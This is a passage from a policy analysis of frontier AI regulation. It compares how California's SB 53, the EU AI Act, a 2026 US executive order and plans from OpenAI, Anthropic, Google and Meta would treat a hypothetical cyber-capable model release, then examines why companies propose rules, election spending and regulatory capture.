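To compare the company plans with the government rules, suppose that a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, all of it from AI, wants to release a new model in three weeks. It trained the model with 4 x 10^25 operations and has never trained a larger one. Its own tests show that the model is good at cyberattacks. The company will sell access in California and the EU but won't publish the weights.

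Three sets of government rules already exist: California's SB 53, the EU AI Act, and the executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The plans from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have no legal force, so this section describes what would happen if Congress had adopted them.

### The release at 4 x 10^25 operations

SB 53 requires nothing of the company because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Smaller models are exempt regardless of their test results. The company could release the model without a safety framework or a risk summary, and the Attorney General would have no grounds to sue under the law.

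Even above the threshold, the law only partly covers this danger. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that made a human hacker far more effective would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, whatever damage the hacker did.

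The EU AI Act covers the model because it presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, so this company should already have done so. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but its own cyberattack results would weaken that argument. Article 55 imposes the four duties that the Code of Practice spells out, which include evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Article 53 also requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. CSIS found that no US state law is as broad.

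The company can release the model without the Commission's approval, and the Commission's main powers apply afterwards. It can demand documents, test the model and ask the company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company ignores such a request or breaches its duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company the limit would be $150 million. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring earlier models into line. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on August 2, 2026.

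The company would also meet both of Anthropic's criteria, 10^25 operations and $500 million in AI revenue. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require it to test the model for offensive cyber risk. It would have to publish a system card with the release if the model was "materially more capable" in a listed risk area than the company's earlier releases, or had materially weaker safeguards. Anthropic does not define "materially". The company would have to certify each year that it was following its own safety framework, and would face civil penalties for misrepresenting this. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator, but the evaluator would not have to finish a review within the three weeks.

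Under Anthropic's plan, the agency could act on a high cyberattack score only if the company or its evaluator also found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards running. Anthropic doesn't define "significant" either. If the company refused to test the model or publish the system card, the agency could seek fines and a ban on further releases until the company complied.

OpenAI's plan would require CAISI, once it had the capacity, to test "the most capable frontier models", but gives no threshold for determining whether this model is one of them. CAISI would also have a legal deadline, but the plan doesn't state its length. If the deadline were 30 days and CAISI used them all, the company would launch at least nine days late. If it were two weeks, the company could launch on time even if CAISI had not finished. The company would make the final decision, and OpenAI specifies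 no penalty for refusing the test.

Google's plan would at first exclude this company, because a developer joins FARO only after training a frontier model, and the starting threshold is 10^26. Google treats that figure as a placeholder for a test of whether a model can "meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks", which this model would probably meet at its present size. Google also wants "frontier labs" to give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security. It is unclear whether a company below the threshold would count as a frontier lab for that purpose.

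Under Meta's plan, the three weeks would matter less because the government would already have received partly trained versions of the model. If the company also copied Meta's own arrangement, its independent directors would check the release against safety criteria they had approved. Meta does not define which developers count as frontier labs, and Zuckerberg proposes no penalty for a lab that withholds its partly trained versions. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of external audits in the plan.

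### The executive order's voluntary test

The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", and the order does not take training compute into account.

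The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". It can then work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14.

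The order is meant to find systems like the example model, but the company cannot determine for itself whether the model qualifies because the tests are classified. With three weeks left before launch, it could offer the government at most 21 days, and fewer if it planned to give partners early access, since the period ends when partners receive the model. Giving the full 30 days would delay the launch by at least nine days. The company could also decline, as the order contains no penalty for doing so and Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

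On August 4, three days after the 60-day deadline, the government was still reviewing a draft of the framework with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details.

Some details of the government's framework leaked. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), it reportedly covers closed-source models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined those capabilities or risks. Officials wanted models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints, nearly the opposite of what Zuckerberg proposed a few days later.

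The review reportedly covers only closed-source models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model if the government finds a problem after release, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the example company published its weights, the model would be harder to control but, under the reported criteria, would no longer be reviewed.

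### The same release at 2 x 10^26 operations

If the company had used five times as much computing power, only two of the seven answers would clearly change. The first is California's, because SB 53's duties would apply. The company would have to publish a safety framework and, by release day, a summary of its risk assessments. It would also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

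None of this has to delay the launch, because the law sets no waiting period and gives no official the power to stop a release. If the company refused to publish, the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation, or 0.02% of its annual revenue.

Google's plan would now cover the company too, so before the release it would have to attest to FARO that its testing met "appropriate standards". Google does not define those standards or name a penalty for refusing to attest. Under OpenAI's plan, a model of this size would be more likely to count among the "most capable", but the plan gives no figure, so nobody could be sure.

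| Regime | At 4 x 10^25 | At 2 x 10^26 | Who decides on the release | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | Unclear | Probably covered | The company, after a CAISI test | Unspecified "consequences" |
| Anthropic's plan | Covered | Covered | The company, unless an agency or court intervenes on one of four grounds | Fines linked to worldwide revenue; possible ban on further releases |
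| Google's plan | Not covered at first | Covered | The company, after attesting to FARO | Not stated |
| Meta's plan | Unclear; "frontier" undefined | Unclear, but more likely | The company and its directors | No penalty |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Covered | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | The company; the Commission can seek withdrawal later | Up to $150 million in this example |
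| June 2 order | Depends on classified tests | Depends on classified tests | The company | No penalty in the order |

A model can also cross a threshold after its first training run. SB 53 counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The company with the smaller model would therefore cross the threshold if it used a further 6 x 10^25 operations to improve that model. The law probably doesn't cover a business that lightly fine-tunes another company's large model, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

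Recital 111, part of the EU Act's explanatory preamble, counts the computing power used to produce synthetic training data with another model, but SB 53 does not mention it. A company that trains a small model on a larger one's output may therefore report a higher total under the EU Act than under SB 53.

### Is training compute the right test?

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

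SB 53 does not treat a model trained with less than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, so the law requires no risk summary when a company releases one. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a rival with equally capable models could stay below the threshold and have no obligations under the law. The legislature foresaw part of this problem, writing in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Kaplan's figures show that the law already fails to cover models at the frontier of capability from one of the largest developers.

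The law's scope was narrow from the start. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold.

Better training methods explain much of this. In an example from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, developers triple the efficiency of their methods every year. At that pace, a company in December 2026 could use a little under 3 x 10^25 operations to match a model that needed 10^26 when Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The model in the smaller example would take more operations than that, and California's law would still not cover it.

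The 10^25 threshold that the EU and Anthropic use would cover the example model at both sizes. We can't tell from Kaplan's disclosure how many Claude models it would cover, because "under 10^26" could also mean below 10^25. A lower threshold also helps only temporarily. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, in about two years 10^25 operations will produce what 10^26 produces today.

The alternative is to define a frontier model by what it can do. Google argues that a threshold based on operations is "both over- and under-broad", since it covers large models that may be harmless and misses smaller ones that may be dangerous. A capability threshold would treat the example model the same at both sizes if both versions were equally good at cyberattack, which is what matters to a potential victim. ARI, whose plan starts at 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training costs, also wants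 the regulator to adopt a capability definition eventually. Anthropic says a capability definition may make sense later, and the June 2 order already uses one.

A serious practical drawback of capability thresholds is that test results arrive only after the developer has paid to build the model and perhaps chosen a launch date. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a company that would rather not be covered has a reason to test less thoroughly. Independent testers would reduce that problem. The June 2 order adds another problem because its standard is classified, so developers cannot prepare for it.

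By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The law requires the department to consider how early and how simply a company can tell whether it is covered, which favours using compute as the test. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify the answer, and here Kaplan's remark about public estimates counts against compute. Any change would need a new law.

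Combining the two would probably be better. Companies above a low compute threshold would have to test their models, and the results would determine which models carried heavier duties. Anthropic's plan is fairly close to this, since it uses compute and money to identify developers and requires a system card when dangerous capability materially increases.

### What Washington did in the summer of 2026

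In June 2026 the US government took two models off the market without using any of these rules. Its concern had grown since April, when Anthropic restricted the release of an earlier Mythos model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered having the government review models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which companies would release models "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary.

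Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The next day, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald. It probably did so because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

The legal basis was export control law, which lets the government restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Section 3(c) of the June 2 order did not prevent this, because it limits what that section can authorise without restricting the government's other powers.

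The episode had no fixed length. By June 18 the White House and Anthropic had reportedly begun drafting a joint framework for assessing risk. Axios reported that the negotiations lasted two and a half weeks, which would mean they ended around June 30. According to Fortune, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

Fortune reported that government officials "worked closely" with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9. The legal basis for this review was presumably OpenAI's consent, since the company already had an agreement with CAISI for testing before release and there is no sign of an order like the one against Anthropic. The review took place before the government had finished the framework that the June 2 order called for. Officials do not appear to have published the standard they applied or how long they had the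 model. On July 21 Google said that it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

In its August proposal, ARI complained that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" is hard to support from these cases, which include one forced withdrawal and two reviews that look cooperative. The complaint about criteria is stronger, because neither Anthropic's customers nor its competitors could tell what had made the two models unacceptable in June or acceptable afterwards.

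OpenAI released GPT-5.6 less than four weeks after June 12, when the government showed that it could take a competitor's models off the market overnight. After that, a company's consent to testing was also less clearly voluntary. The Next Web (2026) described the reviews in late June as voluntary "at least in name", relaying a New York Times report that the White House had pressed Meta over them. Meta had not publicly confirmed the report. The example company would have to consider that refusing the voluntary test carries no penalty under the June 2 order but could lead the government to use export controls.

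Government discretion let officials act within a day on a danger that no federal statute addressed, and the models came back with stronger security. A compute threshold might not have covered those models. The disadvantage of discretion was that Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no date by which the restriction had to end.

It also left the government's motives open to doubt. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon on March 9 after the department labelled the company a national security threat. Nothing in the public record shows that the June order was retaliation, but without published criteria outsiders cannot rule that out. Anthropic's plan would address this by barring the agency from disadvantaging a developer on grounds unrelated to its models' risks or test results.

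Under the statute ARI proposes, senior officials could still halt a release or recall a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court could uphold the order only if it had substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If those rules had applied on June 12, the government would have had to go to court by June 15 or let the restriction end.

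### What companies and governments each do better

Developers know their own models best, and SB 53 relies on this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own risk management and public bodies can check the results. It adds that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Governments know more about attackers, and OpenAI lists classified intelligence and secure computing environments among the resources no private company can replicate. In the example, the company can measure how well its model finds software flaws, while the NSA has a better idea of which flaws a hostile state would use.

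Some of the experts who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since moved to AI developers or government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires. These moves spread knowledge, but they also make it harder to find a qualified reviewer with no ties to a developer.

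Companies can update their tests faster, changing them for each new model, while California needs a new law to change one number. Governments can act faster in an emergency, as Commerce did in June. Unlike the June intervention, OpenAI's plan gives companies a date after which they may release a model, even if it has not been tested.

A public agency has an advantage in independence because it does not profit from the release. The US government is not entirely neutral, though, because it also buys AI models and has been in court against one of the companies it reviews. Anthropic's proposal to assign highly rated evaluators at random would protect independence better than SB 53, under which a company need only disclose how far it used outside evaluators.

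The OpenAI and Anthropic plans would give the public an outsider's findings, which is more than it learns from the federal government's voluntary scheme. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary instead.

Only governments can make an unwilling company comply, and their powers differ widely. California can impose a fine, but one too small to matter much to a company with $5 billion in revenue. The US government can use export controls, but without a published standard a company cannot know what would satisfy it. The EU has a published threshold and can impose a large fine and seek a model's withdrawal. However, it does not require approval before release, so a model that was strong at cyberattack could be in use for weeks before the Commission finished testing it.

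## Why companies propose rules for themselves

A company that asks for regulation usually says it is worried about danger. It might say the same if it wanted a weak law in place of a strong one, or a rule that would hurt its competitors. The motive matters because a company that restrains itself only to avoid a law will probably relax once the threat of the law has passed. Outsiders cannot see what executives believe, but they can check which motive best fits what companies have done.

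| Motive | What a company would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forestalling a stricter law | Volunteer more when a law looks likely, less when the threat fades | Backing a binding law that goes beyond its own practice |
| Replacing many state laws with one | Back a federal law that displaces state laws | Opposing preemption |
| Raising rivals' costs | Seek duties that rivals find harder to bear | Exempting those rivals |
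| Escaping a race | Seek rules that bind every competitor | Asking for rules to stay voluntary |
| Limiting liability | Ask for legal protection in return for compliance | Accepting lawsuits despite compliance |
| Winning public trust | Favour promises the public notices | Taking costly precautions out of sight |
| Sincere concern | Accept costs that bring no commercial return | Dropping precautions once they become expensive |

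### Forestalling a stricter law

The main theory of forestalling comes from environmental economics. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model a polluting industry and consumers who want it to pollute less. The firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law, which means informing themselves, organising and lobbying. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and the strictness of the law depends on what each side spends. The firms can prevent the campaign by cleaning up just enough that consumers no longer find a law worth campaigning for.

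A voluntary safety framework can save a company money if it makes a strict law less likely. As a hypothetical example, suppose a strict AI law would cost a company $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is $50 million. If a voluntary framework cost $20 million and cut that chance to 20%, the law's expected cost would fall to $20 million. The company's total expected cost would then be $40 million, which is $10 million less than without the framework.

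Self-regulation pays if it costs less than the cost of the law multiplied by the reduction in the probability that the law passes. Here that is 30% of $100 million, or $30 million. Fairly small changes in these figures reverse the result.

| Case | Expected cost without a framework | Expected cost with one | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $50 million | $40 million | Framework |
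| Framework cuts the chance only to 35% | $50 million | $55 million | No framework |
| Framework costs $35 million | $50 million | $55 million | No framework |
| Law has a 20% chance, which the framework cuts to 5% | $20 million | $25 million | No framework |
| Law would cost only $60 million | $30 million | $32 million | No framework |

Each company also has a reason to let others adopt frameworks instead. Suppose five companies face the same law, and each framework lowers the chance that it passes by six percentage points. If all five adopt one, each has the expected cost of $40 million from the example. If one company leaves this to the other four, it faces a 26% chance of the law and pays nothing for a framework, so its expected cost is $26 million. A company that acted alone would have an expected cost of $64 million. In the 1998 working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*,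 Maxwell and colleagues show that firms that don't coordinate can still prevent a law if each knows its own contribution is decisive, but in fewer circumstances than firms that do. They conclude that antitrust policy should let firms coordinate on voluntary standards.

Research outside AI offers some evidence for the theory. Between 1987 and 1992, American factories cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 40%, although no regulation required it. Maxwell and colleagues found that releases per dollar of goods were lower in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less likely to seek stricter environmental rules, especially when every company in an industry joined.

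Maxwell and colleagues' model assumes that a voluntary clean-up is binding, for example because a firm has built it into its factory. Under this and certain other conditions, they find that consumers also gain when firms forestall a law. The assumption fits AI badly because an AI company's board can rewrite its safety framework. The company could adopt a strict framework while legislators debate a law, then weaken the framework after the legislators lose interest, leaving the public with neither the law nor a strict framework.

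The timing of the companies' promises broadly fits the theory. The White House commitments came two months after Altman and senators discussed licensing, and the companies meant them to last until comparable regulation took effect. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop, and one reason it gave was that American politics had turned against regulation. In June, after the White House had considered reviewing models before release, three companies published blueprints for federal regulation. But the threat of a law and the apparent danger of AI had both grown that spring, because the Anthropic model that alarmed officials also gave the companies more reason to worry. The timing alone doesn't show which the companies were responding to.

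In California, voluntary frameworks did not prevent a law, and legislators cited them as a reason to pass one. A framework could still save a company money. Suppose that, in the original example, the framework also creates a 60% chance of a mild law that costs $5 million more than the framework. The expected total is then $43 million, still less than $50 million.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

A company can also lobby over the text of a coming law to reduce the cost of complying with it. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper on the draft AI Act. It addressed whether general-purpose systems should count as "high-risk", a category with strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a language model it sold at the time, was not high-risk by itself. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), Microsoft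 and Google had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed the lobbying in June 2023. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it gave the makers of powerful "foundation models" more limited duties. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concludes that OpenAI had succeeded. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said the company "got what they asked for", according to International Business Times. The white paper shows what OpenAI wanted, but not that OpenAI's lobbying caused the change, since two much larger companies had asked for much the same thing. The Act adopted in 2024 does put duties on general-purpose models, through a separate category.

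Meanwhile, Altman was publicly asking for regulation. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* recounts that nine days after proposing licensing to the US Senate in May 2023, he warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, and the EU's industry commissioner called this "blackmail". Altman explained that "the details really matter". The two positions are compatible, since a company might accept a licence for a few very powerful models and still object to heavy duties on a product it already sells. That arrangement would also have cost OpenAI less at the time than complying with the Act's high-risk rules.

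### One law instead of many

In an August 2024 letter to Senator Scott Wiener opposing California's SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, "rather than a patchwork of state laws". It objected to state bodies overseeing chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not name any safety duty it could not meet. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision" of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

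OpenAI's preference for federal rules seems real, because it has lasted. In the same letter, OpenAI endorsed a bill to give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute. The institute later became CAISI, the office at the centre of the company's 2026 blueprint. OpenAI also accepted state rules on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and it would now similarly leave youth protection to the states.

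The blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* asked whether OpenAI would support SB 1047 if it were a federal bill. The company's 2026 blueprint suggests that it would support only part of it. OpenAI now backs federal testing and outside audits, but not a ban on dangerous releases, which SB 1047 included. So OpenAI objected partly because SB 1047 was a state bill and partly because of how strict it was.

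How much a single federal law would save a company depends on how different the state laws are. Suppose a company spends $3 million a year complying with each of ten unrelated state laws, and a federal law would cost it $12 million a year. Replacing the ten would save $18 million a year. If the states copied one another, the company could reuse most of its paperwork and the saving could disappear. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are already largely alike, so preempting state laws is worth more to developers as protection against a stricter future state law than as a way to cut costs. This makes the wish for a single law hard to distinguish from an attempt to forestall stricter rules.

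Companies differ in how much they want a single set of rules. Anthropic opposes federal preemption of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, so wanting a single set of rules cannot be its main reason for seeking regulation. OpenAI has supported one state law, Illinois's SB 315, but it treats state laws as a step toward a federal one.

### Raising rivals' costs

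A rule that costs every company the same amount hurts small companies most. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. The large developer might welcome such a rule because it would take a far larger share of a smaller competitor's revenue.

A revenue threshold changes the result. If the duties start at $500 million, as in California's SB 53, the small developer pays nothing and gains an advantage over the large one. The burden then falls hardest on companies just above the threshold. A developer whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would take on $10 million in compliance costs, about 2% of its revenue and roughly twenty times the large developer's share.

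Most recent proposals set high thresholds for regulation, whereas a company that wanted to burden start-ups would ask for low ones. Anthropic's financial test exempts small companies, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups' weaker models. The licensing proposals of 2023 were more open to suspicion of this motive. Brookings pointed out that licensing can protect companies that already hold a licence, because a newcomer needs a licensing authority's approval before it can compete for customers.

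OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, ThePrint reported. This is evidence against the claim that the bill would have protected the largest developers from competition, since that protection would have given them a reason to support it. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* treats OpenAI's opposition as a refutation of the claim that the bill would give it a monopoly. That is a little too strong, because a company may oppose a law that hurts its rivals more if the law still hurts the company badly enough.

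The theory works better for larger rivals. A former congressional staffer suggested to researchers in 2024 that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to meet the same standard. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could be an example, since the company said the law would formalize what it already did, while xAI had more catching up to do. A rule that assumes a developer can withdraw a model is also much harder for developers of open models to follow than for companies that sell access.

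### A race neither company can leave alone

Companies also say they would be more careful if their competitors had to be. Game theory can model this argument as a simple game in which two developers each choose whether to take time over safety or to rush. The invented numbers below show what each combination of choices is worth to them, with company A's result first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
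|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A rushes** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

Consider two companies, A and B, that each choose whether to be careful or to rush. If B is careful, A's payoff is 10 for rushing and 8 for being careful. If B rushes, A's payoff is 5 for rushing and 2 for being careful. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore rush and get 5, although they would prefer the 8 that each would get if both were careful. A promise to be careful does not help, because each company gains by breaking it.

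Being careful is worth 8 to a company if its rival is also careful and 2 if its rival rushes. With a penalty of 4, rushing is worth 6 against a careful rival and 1 against one that rushes, so each company does better by being careful whatever the other does. With a penalty of 2.5, rushing is worth 7.5 against a careful rival and 2.5 against one that rushes, so each company would be careful only if it expected the other to be. A weak rule may therefore work only among companies that trust one another.

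If the argument is right, developers will ask for binding rules that cover all their competitors. Anthropic's conduct fits this well. It weakened its own promise because rivals had made no equivalent one, then asked Congress for a law with penalties. OpenAI's plan fits less well because it would let a developer go ahead after a bad test result, so careful companies would still have to worry about careless competitors. No US law could solve the problem completely if a foreign developer was not bound by it.

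Zuckerberg in effect disputes the numbers in the table. If slower American development helps China and leaves defenders without the best tools, two careful companies might be worse off than two that rush, and there would be no dilemma. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 also fits the theory poorly, because in the game no company slows down alone. Either Anthropic thought it could delay without falling too far behind, or it cared about something beyond its competitive position.

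### Liability, public trust and sincere concern

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has asked for a broad safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability as long as they complied with the rules, and both of their federal blueprints expressly leave companies open to lawsuits. A company mainly worried about lawsuits would ask for such protection. Companies could still benefit indirectly, because a clean audit would help a developer argue in court that it had taken reasonable care, even if the auditor had checked only that the developer followed its own process.

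Companies that want public trust are likely to make promises that people notice. An expert interviewed in 2024 said that some companies simply wanted "to look good". Companies' low scores on the White House commitment to secure model weights fit this motive, though they may also have scored low because they keep their security measures secret.

Companies probably don't propose rules mainly to become popular, since most of the rules concern catastrophic risks rather than electricity prices or jobs. They did have more need of public goodwill by late 2026, as voters had rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Dario Amodei has addressed jobs as well. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he proposed wage insurance and called opposition to data centres largely an outlet for economic anxiety.

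Sincere concern is the hardest motive to test, because a company with any of the other motives would also claim it. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Actions that cost a company money are better evidence than essays. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models delayed sales while it was preparing to offer shares to investors, which is hard to explain as marketing alone. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all loosened earlier commitments. People who don't want more rules can also be sincere, and Zuckerberg may believe just as firmly that delay is dangerous.

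### Election spending in 2025 and 2026

Donations are another way to compare what people in the industry say with what they pay for. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

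| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

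AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The $250 million figure in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) includes $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. The $79 million excludes state elections, where groups on both sides also spent money, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

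Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The gift may still free other donations for campaigns.

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on the primary race of Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. That was 42% of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries. Stan's figures for the same race add up to slightly more. Leading the Future opposed Bores over his position on AI safety, but Micah Lasher, who beat him in the Democratic primary in June, also campaigned on AI safety.

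After that the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that AI and crypto groups together had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future, which started with about $100 million, had just over $20 million left.

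The campaign against Bores is strong evidence that some of the industry's largest donors wanted to stop state regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026) describes the spending as an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Yet in the month of the primary, OpenAI published a blueprint that would carry the main duties of the RAISE Act into federal law. Brockman's donations are his own and don't show what OpenAI wants as a company. A donor or company could also accept a law's contents and still want to discourage states from writing the next one. Public First's spending is equally consistent with sincere concern and with the race theory, since Anthropic would gain from a rule that bound its competitors.

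### Has the industry captured AI policy?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. In AI debates, the concern raised most often is that large companies ask for heavy regulation to keep small ones out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found that experts worried more about companies using their influence to keep regulation weak.

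In January and February 2024, they interviewed 17 people from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them doubted that barriers to entry mattered when a training run already costs a billion dollars. The $10 million compliance cost in the earlier example would add 1% to that. Another thought companies were not seeking such barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason no longer applies, so the same experts might worry more about competition today.

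The researchers also asked how companies exert influence. Agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through universities and research funding in 10. Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four, but the interviews took place before Leading the Future existed. Some experts gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments as examples of agenda-setting. State laws later used company frameworks, which supports these examples. Wei and colleagues stress that such influence is not always harmful.

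Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Under the researchers' definition, a policy is captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. The removal of audits from California's SB 53 comes close, because it responded to industry opposition and went against the advice of the state's own experts. But someone who thinks early audits would have been a costly formality would say the public lost little from their removal.

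Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, take a much darker view and call the situation an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common kinds were efforts to shape public debate, and breaches or contentious interpretations of existing law. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. The study shows how varied the methods are. A company that calls a rule red tape has not necessarily changed the rule, however, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not measure how far capture has gone.

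Academic writers also disagree about how likely regulatory capture is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials depend on those firms for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry.

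Research can carry undisclosed industry influence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a well-known article on AI policy had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies, including Meta. A legislator who read the article would have taken it for the view of independent academics.

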